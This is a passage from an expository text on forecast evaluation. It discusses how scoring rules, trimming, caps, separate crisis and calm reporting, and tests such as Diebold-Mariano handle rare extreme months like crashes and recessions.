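The logarithm of zero is undefined, so using a log scale with zero counts means choosing an arbitrary constant to add. Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every count. A much smaller constant, such as 0.001, gives the smallest countries the most weight, and a very large one makes the peaks dominate again. The transformation did not deal with every outlier. Bosse and colleagues also removed about 13% of the observations as data anomalies, and a few forecasts (fewer than 0.2% for each model) that were wildly wrong and influenced the averages too much. They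 add that an ordinary evaluation should usually count such forecasts.

A log scale offers little in the comparisons where March 2020 or October 1987 was decisive. It doesn't change differences in log score, because it rescales both densities at the outcome by the same factor. Ataei and colleagues had already taken the logarithm of their dispersion index, and March 2020 was still about seven standard deviations above the normal model's forecast. Returns can be negative, so one would have to take the logarithm of the price ratio instead, which turns a 17% fall into a slightly larger one of 18.6%.

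### QLIKE for volatility forecasts

When the target is a variance, squared error involves the fourth power of returns. A common alternative is the QLIKE loss, which Patton's work on volatility forecasts helped to make standard. For a forecast variance $h$ and a measured variance $s^2$, it is

$$\frac{s^2}{h}-\ln\frac{s^2}{h}-1 .$$

QLIKE is zero when the forecast is exactly right, and lower is better. It depends only on the ratio of the two variances, so the unit of measurement cannot affect the ranking. Bolin and Wallin credit Patton, among others, with pointing out the importance of this property. The analyst never observes the true variance and must use an estimate $s^2$, such as the squared return. The difference in QLIKE between two forecasts is linear in $s^2$, so noise that averages out leaves the expected ranking unchanged.

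QLIKE greatly reduces the influence of volatile periods that the models predicted. If volatility triples and a forecast overstates the variance by 50% both before and after, its expected excess loss is the same in both periods under QLIKE, but 81 times as large in the volatile period under squared error.

QLIKE corrects well for unequal volatility, but it leaves the effect of an unexpected crash almost as large as before or makes it slightly larger. With the squared return as $s^2$, QLIKE equals minus twice the log score of a normal forecast centred on zero, apart from terms that are the same for every model, so it must rank A and B as the log score does. The −17% month again cancels 70 ordinary months, compared with 60 under squared error on the variance.

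### Medians and trimmed means

The methods so far change each month's score, but an analyst can instead change how the scores are combined. Armstrong and Collopy compared error measures on nearly 200 economic series in 1992. They recommended the median of relative errors (a method's absolute error divided by that of a random walk) for choosing among forecasting methods when there are few series. They summarised errors across series, but an analyst can apply the same idea across months by taking the median score difference, or by dropping the highest and lowest differences before averaging.

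In the five-year test of A and B, the crash month has the lowest difference, at −3.03 nats. The highest is at most 0.223 nats, the most A can gain in one month. Dropping both months leaves A ahead by about 0.040 nats a month, compared with 0.043 if the analyst excludes only the crash. A leads under both methods. The two methods can produce different winners only if A's total lead across the other 59 months is between zero and 0.223 nats.

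Trimming therefore excludes months by formula, so nobody has to argue that a particular month was exceptional. But it still selects months by their outcomes, which gives forecasters the same incentive to ignore rare events in every test, including those without a crisis. Suppose that returns have a standard deviation of 5%, so that B is exactly right. B's average lead over A is then 0.058 nats a month. In a typical five-year test, trimming one month from each end of the distribution reduces that lead to roughly 0.035, because the month with the largest return is also the best evidence for B.

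The median score difference is worse, because when comparing predictive densities it can favour the wrong model however much data there is. Even if B is right, A scores higher whenever the return is within 4.45% of zero, which happens in 63% of months, and the median difference favours A by 0.095 nats. The sign of the median depends on which model scores higher in most months, and a forecast that is somewhat too narrow usually does.

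### Caps before and after scoring

Capping keeps every month but limits how bad any score can be. The organisers of the US influenza challenge set any log score below −10 to −10. Bracher and colleagues point out that the score is then no longer proper. Once an outcome's probability is low enough to reach the cap, reducing it further doesn't worsen the score if that outcome occurs, so a forecaster can improve their expected score by moving that probability to likelier outcomes.

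In the dispersion test, the same cap would have raised the normal model's score for March 2020 from −26.6 to −10, removing almost all of the difference between it and the Student-t model. The effect of a cap on density scores also depends on the unit of returns. A's score is −11.3 when returns are in percent, so the cap would change it, but −6.7 when they are in decimals, so the cap would have no effect.

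Bolin and Wallin show how to build a cap into the CRPS without losing propriety. They replace every distance in the formula with the smaller of that distance and a constant $c$:

$$\mathbb E\min(|X-y|,c)-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\min(|X-X'|,c).$$

The cap applies to both the forecast error and the forecast's own spread, so a forecaster still gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. One simulation included a large added error in one of 100 or 200 observations. The error made choosing the wrong model more likely under every score, but the increase was smaller with the capped versions.

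Because $c$ is fixed, the cap protects only against misses that are large in absolute terms. A miss of 3 points may be extreme in a very calm month, but a cap of 12 would not affect it. Bolin and Wallin knew of no proper score that protects against outliers relative to the true scale of each observation, since that scale is unknown.

The table shows, for each score, how many ordinary months of A's lead a single crash cancels. The weighted scores use the region from −12% to 12%, and the capped CRPS uses $c=12$.

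| Score | Fall of 17% | Fall of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 70 | 158 |
| QLIKE, with squared returns | 70 | 158 |
| Squared error of the variance | 60 | 134 |
| Censored likelihood | 42 | 42 |
| Scaled CRPS | 37 | 58 |
| CRPS | 18 | 18 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 17 | 17 |
| Capped CRPS | 15 | 11 |

A five-year test has 59 months besides the crash, so after a fall of 17%, B wins on the first three scores and A wins on the rest. The result also depends on the region used for the censored likelihood score. If the region runs only from −8% to 8%, the crash cancels 22 months under that score instead of 42.

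### Choosing which errors matter

The main objection to all these methods is that choosing a score means choosing which errors matter. An analyst who moves from the log score to the CRPS has decided that giving a crash a very low probability is a less serious error, and the table shows that this decision alone can change the winner. Calling the CRPS more robust makes that judgement sound like a technical improvement.

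The judgement can be a bad one. In the example with crises in 2% of months, an investor who wanted reserves to cover all but the worst 1% of months needed reserves of 25%. Suppose another forecaster gives crises the right probability but expects falls of only 12% to 14%. The censored score with a central region detects A's neglect of crises, but it can't distinguish this other forecast from the honest one. An investor who relied on the other forecast would hold reserves of only about 13%.

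Defenders of limiting an outlier month's weight reply that any score involves a choice about how much different errors count, even the log score with every month counted in full. Bracher and colleagues argue that this choice should depend on the consequences of the errors, and they favour giving more weight to places and weeks with many deaths. Bosse and colleagues, who include Bracher, reply that a health authority may care most about a rise from low numbers, and missing such a rise produces only small absolute errors. They recommend reporting results on more than one scale, and suggest that users could combine several scores with explicit weights.

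The reply is correct, but it doesn't make all the methods equally good. A proper score with limited penalties still gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, and someone who cares little about the size of rare losses can defend using it. Trimming, medians and caps applied after scoring remove that reason. The investor in the example needs a score that depends on the size of the fall, because the investor's cost does.

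## The case for reporting crisis and calm periods separately

An analyst can count a crisis month in full, leave it out or limit its weight, but each method still produces one average error per model. Some researchers object to relying on that average at all, because a model can forecast better than its rival in recessions and worse the rest of the time, and a single average can't show both. These researchers report the periods separately and show how the difference between the two models' errors accumulated over the test.

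Boriss Siliverstovs, an economist at Latvia's central bank, argues for reporting crisis and calm periods separately in several studies of GDP forecasts. In a short summary of the argument, Siliverstovs calls recessions a "bonanza for forecasters", because a few turbulent quarters can overturn the evidence from many calm ones and make an elaborate model look better than it usually is.

### A running total of the differences

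Let $e_{1,t}$ and $e_{2,t}$ be the errors of two point forecasts for period $t$. The cumulative sum of squared forecast error differences is

$$D_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(e_{1,s}^2-e_{2,s}^2\big).$$

Goyal and Welch introduced this measure in their 2008 study of stock-return predictors. Over a test of $T$ periods, $D_T/T$ is the difference between the two mean squared forecast errors, so a plot of $D_t$ shows both the overall result and when it arose.

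If the line rises steadily, the first model regularly makes larger errors, and if it falls steadily, the second does. A roughly level line means that neither has a lasting advantage. A jump means that the squared errors differed by an unusually large amount in one period. That period decided the ranking if subtracting the jump from the line's final value changes its sign.

The same plot works for log scores. For the Student-t and normal models in the dispersion test, almost all of the lead would appear as a single step in March 2020.

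### Adding observations in order of influence

The running total is in squared percentage points, but most papers report relative errors. Siliverstovs (2021), in *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy*, proposes a companion measure in those terms. The analyst sorts the periods by the absolute difference between the two squared errors, from smallest to largest, and recomputes the relative error each time another period is added:

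$$R_k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_{1,(i)}^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_{2,(i)}^2}-1,$$

where $(i)$ is the $i$-th period in the sorted order. A value of −0.2 means that the first model's mean squared error over those $k$ periods is 20% lower. The last value is the ordinary result for the whole test, and the last few steps show how much of it came from the most influential periods.

Sorting matters because, in calendar order, one huge early error would dominate every later value. A rolling average eventually drops that error, but the width of its window is arbitrary and it doesn't show what each period contributed. For GDP, Siliverstovs sorts the expansion quarters before the recession quarters, so the value at the last expansion quarter is the result for expansions alone.

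### Euro area growth, 2006 to 2020

Siliverstovs applies both measures to forecasts of euro area GDP growth for the 59 quarters from the first quarter of 2006 to the third quarter of 2020. Fourteen of these were recession quarters: five in the financial crisis, six in the European debt crisis and three in the pandemic. Each forecast was made just after the quarter ended, before the first official GDP estimate.

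The study compares three models, all fitted on an expanding window. A factor model extracts a common movement from GDP and five monthly indicators of industrial production, orders, exports and economic sentiment. The historical mean forecasts the average growth rate so far. An autoregression uses growth in the previous two quarters. The table gives their mean squared forecast errors (lower is better).

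| Period | Historical mean | Factor model | Autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 59 quarters | 5.859 | 2.209 | 17.944 |
| 56 quarters to the end of 2019 | 0.474 | 0.184 | 0.449 |
| 45 expansion quarters | 0.066 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| 14 recession quarters | 24.482 | 9.030 | 75.365 |
| 11 recession quarters to the end of 2019 | 2.146 | 0.577 | 1.959 |

The factor model's error is 62% below the historical mean's over the whole test, but it is 33% higher in expansions and 63% lower in recessions. Over the 45 expansion quarters, the factor model's squared errors add up to only about 1 point more than the historical mean's. Over the 14 recession quarters, they add up to about 216 points less, and about 199 of those points come from 2020. On a plot of $D_t$ at that scale, the factor model's gains in the debt crisis are barely visible.

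In the first quarter of 2020, the two measures moved in opposite directions. The factor model's squared error was 14.7 and the historical mean's was 16.9, so $D_t$ moved in the factor model's favour, but $R_k$ moved against it. Adding a quarter lowers $R_k$ only if the ratio of the factor model's squared error to the historical mean's in that quarter is below the ratio over the earlier quarters. The ratio that quarter was 0.87, and the earlier ratio was lower.

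The autoregression was 5% better than the historical mean up to 2019 but had three times its error once 2020 was added. Most of the damage came from the third quarter of 2020. The collapse in the second quarter had distorted the autoregression's coefficients so badly that it forecast a further fall of 17.8%, and GDP rose by 12.7%. That miss makes up 88% of the model's total squared error over nearly 15 years. (Siliverstovs also tests freezing the factor model's coefficients before the pandemic, which concerns how to fit a model rather than how to score it.)

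Siliverstovs concludes that the overall average is biased towards elaborate models, and that nobody would consider the factor model if there were no recessions. But up to 2019, the factor model did only 0.022 points worse than the historical mean per expansion quarter, and 1.57 points better per recession quarter. For someone who wants a low squared error, it is the better choice if more than about one in 72 quarters is a recession quarter. The overall average therefore favours the right model for most users, though it makes that model look better in ordinary times than it is. Separate figures correct this and let readers apply their own estimate of how common recessions will be.

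### The same pattern in US forecasts

Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, compared forecasts of US growth made only with data available at the time. The models included structural models of the whole economy, vector autoregressions and a factor model that switches between regimes. All of them forecast less accurately in recessions. A simple autoregression did about as well as the elaborate models in expansions, but one model did significantly better than the rest in recessions.

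Later work extends the result. Siliverstovs (2021), in *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*, cites a study by Siliverstovs and Wochner of more than 200 US series, in which elaborate models outperformed simpler ones mostly around turning points. In *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, however, forecasts based on components of the national accounts, such as consumer spending, improve on an autoregression most clearly in recessions but also modestly in expansions.

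One quarter also reversed a ranking in the New York Fed study. The bank published weekly forecasts of GDP growth from a factor model, starting about 20 weeks before the first official estimate for each quarter. Siliverstovs compares their accuracy from 2002 to the second quarter of 2020 with that of the historical mean. The table shows how far the factor model's mean squared error was above or below that of the historical mean.

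| Weeks before the official estimate | Expansions | All quarters to the end of 2019 | All quarters to mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +72% | +17% | −5% |
| 10 | +28% | −31% | −82% |
| 0 | −2% | −55% | −69% |

At 20 weeks, the historical mean was ahead of the factor model until the last quarter of the test, when GDP fell at an annual rate of 31.7%. That quarter alone put the factor model in front, although its forecasts in early March 2020 gave no sign of a severe recession. When both forecasts miss by a wide margin, a small difference between them has a large effect on squared error. For example, forecasts of 2% and 1% growth would have squared errors of 1,136 and 1,069. The gap of about 66 points looks like a large improvement on the plot, but both forecasts were for growth. A jump in the plot is therefore a reason to check the forecasts behind it.

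The 10-week row is better evidence of skill. By May the monthly data had turned, and the factor model's forecasts came very close to the eventual figure before drifting upwards again. As a result, over the full test the model appears to forecast best 7 to 12 weeks before the official estimate and worse after that, when it has more data. Up to 2019, by contrast, its accuracy improved as data arrived.

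### Splitting by outcome or by what forecasters knew

Reporting recessions separately has a weakness that the theory of scoring rules predicts. A recession is defined by its outcome, and scoring forecasts on cases selected by outcome rewards forecasters for misreporting what they expect. Suppose that growth is 0.5% in expansions and −1.5% in recessions, that one quarter in five is a recession, and that nobody can tell in advance which it will be. The best forecast is then the average, 0.1%, with a mean squared error of 0.64. Always forecasting 0.5% gives no error in expansions but a mean squared error of 0.80 overall. Always forecasting −1.5% gives no error in recessions but a mean squared error of 3.2 overall. The best overall forecast therefore loses to the first of these in expansions and to the second in recessions.

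False alarms may explain part of the factor model's poor record in expansions. A model that responds to warning signs will sometimes raise false alarms, which count against it in the expansion column, while its correct warnings count only in the recession column. Readers therefore need to consider the two columns together, along with the share of quarters in each.

An analyst can avoid the problem by grouping periods by something forecasters knew beforehand. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, turn this idea into a test. Their null hypothesis is

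$$\mathbb E\big[d_{t+1}\mid \mathcal F_t\big]=0,$$

where $d_{t+1}$ is the score difference and $\mathcal F_t$ is all the information available at time $t$. It means that nobody could have predicted which of the two forecasts would be more accurate.

To run the test for forecasts one period ahead, the analyst chooses a short list $h_t$ of $q$ variables known at time $t$, such as a constant, the last score difference or a business-cycle indicator. The next step is to multiply each score difference by the value of $h_t$ that preceded it and average the products over the $n$ forecasts. Under the null hypothesis, all these averages should be close to zero. With $\bar Z$ for the list of averages and $\hat\Omega$ for the estimated covariance matrix of the products, the statistic is

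$$n\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z,$$

which the analyst compares with a chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom.

With only a constant in $h_t$, this is essentially the Diebold–Mariano test. Suppose instead that $h_t$ contains two indicators, one for periods that began in calm conditions and one for those that began in turbulence. No period belongs to both groups, so the statistic reduces to

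$$\frac{\big(\sum_{\text{calm}}d\big)^2}{\sum_{\text{calm}}d^2}+\frac{\big(\sum_{\text{turbulent}}d\big)^2}{\sum_{\text{turbulent}}d^2},$$

with a 5% threshold of 5.99. A model that is better in turbulence and worse in calm now adds to the statistic in both terms. In an overall average, the two differences would offset each other.

The result depends on the variables in $h_t$. The test can miss a difference that is unrelated to them, and each irrelevant variable reduces the test's power. Giacomini and White also limit the length of the estimation window, which rules out expanding windows.

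### Tests for changes over time and between states

Sometimes the analyst suspects that the ranking changed but has no variable to explain it. The fluctuation test of Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, needs only the dates. The analyst chooses a window of $m$ periods, slides it along the test, and computes for each position

$$F_t=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt m}\sum_{j\in\text{window}}d_j ,$$

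where $\hat\sigma$ estimates the long-run standard deviation of the score differences. If the plot of $F_t$ crosses either of two boundary lines, the test rejects the hypothesis that the models were equally good at every date. The position of the lines depends on $m$ as a share of the test, and allows for the fact that the analyst is looking at many windows at once.

Rossi applies the fluctuation test to forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate, comparing a random walk, the benchmark, with a model that predicts exchange-rate changes from differences in interest rates. Their mean squared errors over the whole test period are almost the same, 0.0245 and 0.0249. The fluctuation test shows that the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

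The test suits gradual changes better than single extreme months. An outlier enters $m$ consecutive windows and shifts $F_t by the same amount in each. With a five-year window, a model that outperformed only in March 2020 could appear better for 60 months. The published version, *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, adds a one-time reversal test for a lasting switch at an unknown date. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest applying standard tests for structural change to the score differences instead.

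Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, link the changes to an observed variable $S_t$ without fixing in advance where one state ends and the other begins. Their basic model is

$$d_{t+1}=\mu+\theta\,\mathbf 1\{S_t\ge\gamma\}+u_{t+1}.$$

The average score difference is $\mu$ when $S_t$ is below the threshold $\gamma$ and $\mu+\theta$ when it is above. If the models are equally good in both states, $\mu$ and $\theta$ are both zero. The analyst tests this for every candidate threshold between the 15th and 85th percentiles of $S_t$, then takes the largest test statistic or an average. Because the threshold has no effect under the null hypothesis, chi-squared critical values don't apply, and the analyst has to simulate the correct ones.

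In one of their simulations, each model was better in one of two equally common states, so the overall difference was zero. The fluctuation test and the unconditional version of Giacomini and White's test rejected equality no more often than chance, however large the differences in each state. The threshold test detected these differences more often as they grew. The fluctuation test might do better if each state lasted a long time. The averaged version of the threshold test rejects too often in small samples. It should reject in 5% of cases, but does so in about 10% with 50 forecasts and 6% to 7% with 200.

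Odendahl and colleagues then forecast the monthly US equity premium from 1966 to 2011 with seven predictors, using GDP growth as the state variable. The term spread, the gap between long and short interest rates on government debt, was no better than the historical average overall ($p=0.57$). But the threshold test found a difference between periods of low growth and other times ($p$ between 0.02 and 0.03). The term spread reduced the mean squared error by about 5% when growth was low and increased it by about 4% otherwise. The result held for other windows and test periods. However, none of the other six predictors showed such a pattern at the 5% level, and seven independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time.

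The low-growth state also covered much more than crises. It included 41% of the months, and about two thirds of those fell outside official recessions. Because of the limits on the threshold, each state must contain at least about 15% of the test months, so in a 252-month test March 2020 would be grouped with at least 36 other months.

*Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025) extends this approach from two forecasting methods to many and applies it to periods of financial stress. It defines those periods using risk factors set by the regulator.

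### Few observations and late dates

Separate reporting divides a small sample into smaller ones. In the two-group statistic above, a group of $k$ periods can contribute at most $k$, because $(\sum d)^2\le k\sum d^2$. The three pandemic quarters in the euro area study could therefore contribute at most 3, which is below the 5% threshold of 3.84 for a single group. All 14 recession quarters together would contribute about 2.4, even though the factor model's error in them was 63% lower. (This is only a rough guide, since the study used an expanding window and dated the recessions afterwards.)

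One episode can also dominate a separate average for recessions. The three recession quarters of 2020 account for 93% of the historical mean's squared error in recessions. Up to 2019, the autoregression's error in recessions was 9% lower than the historical mean's, but with 2020 included it was three times as high. The recession average therefore needs its own running total.

Official recession dates also arrive too late for a forecaster to use. The committee that dates US recessions didn't announce until December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. So even if a table shows that one model works better in recessions and another in expansions, a forecaster can't tell from it which to use this quarter.

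### Choosing a model for the next forecast

Most users still need one forecast. *Forecast Evaluation Tests* separates judging past forecasts from choosing a model for the future, because relative performance may change. To choose a model, Giacomini and White propose regressing past score differences on $h_t$, using the latest value of $h_t$ to predict the next difference, and picking the model with the better predicted score. This rule requires only information available when the choice is made.

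The benefit of such a rule varies by case. For the euro area, using the historical mean in expansions and the factor model in recessions would have reduced the mean squared error by less than 1% compared with always using the factor model, even for an analyst who always knew the phase of the cycle. Up to 2019, the reduction would have been about 10%. On the pre-pandemic figures, the historical mean is the better choice only when the probability of a recession is below about 1.4%, so a user who must pick one model can use the factor model.

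Always using the term spread to forecast the equity premium reduces the mean squared error by 0.8% relative to the historical average. Switching to the term spread only when growth was low would have reduced the error by 2.6%, but that figure benefits from hindsight because Odendahl and colleagues chose the threshold on the same data and measured growth with figures revised long afterwards. They also note that Harvey and others, who monitored predictability as it would have appeared in real time, found periods when the equity premium was predictable, but none in which the term spread predicted it.

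Other signals are more promising. Odendahl and colleagues find that job vacancies and new orders for durable goods improve forecasts of US industrial production when financial conditions are tight. *Probability and Severity of Recessions* estimates the chance of a recession from current information and adds a term based on that estimate to a vector autoregression, which significantly improves the model's out-of-sample forecasts. The New York Fed's forecasts for the second quarter of 2020 turned sharply negative between mid-April and May, well before the official estimate at the end of July. They showed no such drop in early March, so such a signal is more useful once a crisis has begun than just before it.

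Forecasters who combine models don't need to recognise a crisis, because a pool's log score stays close to that of whichever model does best. With equal weights on two models, it is never more than $\ln 2=0.69$ nats below the better one. Rossi's survey finds that combinations of point forecasts are consistently among the best methods across many economic variables, and that equal weights are among the best ways to combine densities. No single switching rule has such broad support, though Rossi adds that most of these comparisons still use tests that assume stable performance.

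## What a test can conclude when one month carries the difference

In any test sample, one of two models has the better average, but it might not lead in another sample. Views on crisis months first divide over whether it would. People who count every month in full treat the crisis as the best evidence available, while those who leave it out can reply that a single event proves nothing about the long run. The Diebold–Mariano test is meant to settle this dispute, but it works badly when one month carries the difference.

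### Why the statistic ends up near one

Suppose that a test has $n$ months, one of them a crisis. Let $\bar d_{\text{ord}}$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the score differences in the other $n-1$ months, and let $d_{\text{crisis}}$ be the difference in the crisis month. For forecasts one month ahead, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is then almost exactly

$$t=\frac{(n-1)\,\bar d_{\text{ord}}+d_{\text{crisis}}}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,s^2+(d_{\text{crisis}}-\bar d_{\text{ord}})^2}} .$$

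The crisis month increases the magnitude of both the total in the numerator and the standard error in the denominator. When $d_{\text{crisis}}$ is much larger in magnitude than everything else, the test statistic is close to $d_{\text{crisis}}/|d_{\text{crisis}}|$, which is 1 or −1. A two-sided 5% test rejects equal accuracy only if the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so it does not reject here.

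In the five-year test of models A and B, the statistic for A's lead is −0.13 if the crash is a fall of 17%, −0.79 if it is 34%, and −0.91 if it is 50%. Over that range, B's lead grows from half a nat to 25 nats but never comes close to being statistically significant.

The formula also implies that adding the crisis month can raise the statistic from $t_0$, its value without that month, to at most about $\sqrt{t_0^2+1}$. One month can therefore make the result significant only if the statistic was already at least about 1.69 without it. A gain larger than the one that produces this maximum lowers the statistic. Suppose a model leads with $t_0=3$ over 59 months and also wins the crisis month. If it wins that month by more than about $21s$, its lead is no longer significant.

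Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove a general version of this result that allows for correlation between months. They let the score difference in one period grow with the sample size. If it grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, the test behaves as usual. If it grows faster, the absolute value of the statistic converges to 1 and the test loses all power. The fluctuation test fails in much the same way because it uses the same variance estimate.

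Iacone and colleagues found the problem in real data when they compared estimates of current-quarter US nominal GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a naive benchmark. Both tests favoured the survey when the COVID-19 period was excluded, but neither did when it was included. They recommend excluding short periods of extreme instability from the main comparison and testing them separately.

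Iacone and colleagues propose the S test for a crisis whose date is known. The analyst takes the squared distance between the crisis month's score difference and the average difference, then checks whether it exceeds the 95th percentile of the same quantity in the other months. The crash in the example of A and B would easily exceed that threshold. The test needs no normal approximation, but it assumes that the other months all come from one stable distribution. It shows only that the two models' relative performance was unusual that month and doesn't measure how often such months occur.

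Whether a statistic near 1 is a failure depends on the question. Iacone and colleagues test whether the models are equally good at every date, and a test that misses an enormous difference at one date has failed. Someone who wants the long-run average difference may find the result reasonable, since one month is not enough to estimate how often such months occur. In the dispersion test, the Student-t model's joint density was 18 million times the normal model's, yet its Diebold–Mariano statistic, computed with the plain standard deviation, cannot be much above 1. These results are compatible because the ratio of densities compares how well two fixed descriptions fit these particular months, while the test concerns whether the average lead would persist in others.

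The standard error can also be too small or too large. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) examines a method that scores each observation with a model fitted to all the others. With one outlier in the simulated data, the estimated difference in log score was biased. The estimated variance of that difference was too small in some small samples where the models were similar, and too large in other cases.

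### Tails so heavy that the variance is infinite

A longer sample usually makes each month less important, and the 1.96 threshold relies on this. That justification fails if the score differences have infinite variance. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, work out how the test behaves in that case.

They describe a tail by its index $\kappa$, the exponent that Taleb and colleagues call $\alpha$:

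$$P(|X|>x)\approx C\,x^{-\kappa}.$$

The variance is infinite if $\kappa$ is below 2, and the mean is not finite if $\kappa$ is below 1. The largest of $n$ observations is typically of order $n^{1/\kappa}$, which grows faster than $\sqrt n$ when $\kappa$ is below 2. So a series with tails this heavy keeps producing months large enough to dominate the statistic, however long the test runs.

Squaring an error halves its tail index. A squared error exceeds $x$ when the error itself exceeds $\sqrt x$, so

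$$P(e^2>x)=P(|e|>\sqrt x)\approx C\,(\sqrt x)^{-\kappa}=C\,x^{-\kappa/2}.$$

Frederiksen and colleagues cite an argument that stock returns have a tail index of 3. If so, returns have a finite variance, but squared errors in forecasting them have an index of 1.5 and an infinite variance. The problem is worse for volatility forecasts. Measured volatility is a sum of squared returns, so its index is 1.5, and squared errors in forecasting it may have an index of 0.75. In that case the mean squared forecast error has no finite long-run value, so a test cannot use it to rank the forecasts.

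The log score of normal forecasts has this problem, but other scores can avoid it. If two Student-t forecasts have the same degrees of freedom and different fixed widths, the difference in their log scores stays bounded however large the return. The difference in CRPS between A and B is also bounded. Both differences therefore have finite variance, however heavy the tails of returns.

Frederiksen and colleagues simulated series of score differences with a true mean of zero, so a 5% test should reject equality 5% of the time. When extreme differences were equally likely in both directions, the Diebold–Mariano test rejected in 3% to 8% of cases, which is tolerable. It did much worse when 90% of the extremes went in one direction. The table gives the rejection rates (%) in that design for the Diebold–Mariano test and a second method, subsampling.

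| Tail index | Diebold–Mariano, 1,000 observations | Diebold–Mariano, 100,000 | Subsampling, 1,000 | Subsampling, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 50.4 | 15.1 |
| 1.3 | 35.2 | 33.0 | 15.3 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 1.7 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 1.9 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The error rate therefore reaches 70% only when the tail is very heavy and the extremes mostly favour the same model. At a tail index of 1.5, the error rate is 16% to 18%, more than three times what it should be. Using a hundred times as much data barely lowers the error rate.

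The false rejections usually favor the model that does slightly better in most months and far worse in rare ones. Most samples contain too few of the rare months, so the average overstates that model's relative performance and the estimated standard deviation is too small. Together, these errors make its lead look significant. A cautious forecast and a bold one produce one-sided extremes of this kind in a crisis.

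Subsampling replaces the normal thresholds with thresholds from the data. The analyst first computes

$$T_n=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^n d_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^n d_t^2}}$$

for the whole sample, then the same ratio for every block of $b$ consecutive observations. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the block ratios become the critical values, and the test rejects equality if $T_n$ lies outside them. If the models are equally good, the ratio has the same limiting distribution in long blocks as in the full sample, whether or not the variance is finite. The analyst never has to estimate the tail index or the variance. The blocks must become longer as the sample grows, but also a smaller share of it, and Frederiksen and colleagues use a length of about $1.5\sqrt n$.

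Subsampling cannot add crises that the sample lacks. A five-year monthly test would have blocks of 11 months, and a single crash would appear in up to 11 of the 50 blocks. In the simulation, with an index of 1.1 and 1,000 observations, equivalent to 83 years of monthly data, subsampling still rejected a true hypothesis half the time.

Frederiksen and colleagues applied both tests to forecasts of daily risk in the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar. Ten methods forecast the 5% quantile, the return that the rate should fall below on only one day in 20. They scored the forecasts on 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025 with the tick loss, which is lower for better forecasts. For a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$ and a return $y$, it is

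$$\tau\,(y-q)+(q-y)^+ .$$

One GARCH model was significantly better than all nine competitors under the Diebold–Mariano test. Its advantage over three simple methods, which estimate the quantile from the last 125, 250 or 500 days, was no longer significant under subsampling. Its advantage over three more elaborate models, whose forecasts respond directly to past scores, remained significant. The score differences between the GARCH model and the 500-day method had an estimated tail index of about 1.5, and 86% of the most extreme differences favored the GARCH model.

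This result doesn't show that the simple methods are as good as the GARCH model. With extremes on that side, a false rejection would more likely favour the simple method, but the Diebold–Mariano test favoured the GARCH model. The block ratios also aren't centred on zero, so a real and steady lead for the GARCH model would widen the range of values that subsampling accepts. For the 500-day method, the statistic of 5.23 falls within that range, which runs from −2.09 to 6.29.

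### Exceedances as the sample size

A test can fail because extreme outcomes are rare, even when they are bounded. Regulators ask banks to forecast limits that losses should exceed on only 2.5% or 1% of days. At the 97.5% level, a window of 250 trading days should contain about six losses beyond the limit, called exceedances. Coelho (2026) argues in *Comparing tail forecasts* that these six exceedances are the effective sample size.

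Under the tick loss, when the return is above both forecasters' limits, the second term is zero for both, and their losses differ by $\tau$ times the distance between the limits. Anyone could calculate this difference before the return is known. Such days always favour the less cautious forecast, and only an exceedance can add information.

Model A's 2.5% limit is a monthly return of −7.84%, and model B's is −9.80%. In a month without an exceedance, A's loss is lower by $0.025\times1.96=0.049$ points. When the return is below both limits, B's loss is lower by 1.91 points, however far the return falls. Suppose that returns are below both limits in 2.5% of months and never between them. The two forecasts then have the same expected loss. But 22% of five-year tests contain no exceedance. In these tests, A's loss is lower by exactly 0.049 points every month, so the standard deviation of the difference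 is zero, the test statistic is infinite, and the test declares A better. A valid 5% test would do so in only 2.5% of cases.

Coelho proves that, in large samples, the probability of this verdict is at least the probability of seeing no exceedance, whichever forecast is better. The problem remains when there are a few exceedances. In one simulation, two forecasters issued 99% intervals with equal expected scores for 250 normally distributed outcomes. The probability that no outcome fell outside the narrower interval was below 0.1%, yet the test declared that interval better in 12% of samples. With heavier tails and changing volatility, the rate was 18.6%. The test declared the wider interval better in at most 2.8% of samples in any design.

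The test wrongly favoured the narrower interval at more than twice the nominal 2.5% rate in every design with fewer than 25 expected misses, and in some with up to 63. Two standard small-sample corrections lowered this rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, because they adjust the variance and the error comes from skewness. A bootstrap version of the test draws many artificial samples from the observed score differences, recomputes the statistic in each, and sets its thresholds from the results. Its error rate stayed at or below 3.6% except in the design with only four expected misses, where it was 6.4%.

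Coelho then compared six risk models on seven stock indices, using data from January 2000 to September 2026. The models forecast the 2.5% limit and the expected shortfall, which is the average return on the days beyond that limit. In separate windows of 250 days, 18% of the comparisons were significant, and 73% of these favoured the less cautious model. Of the significant results favouring the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on all the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more cautious model.

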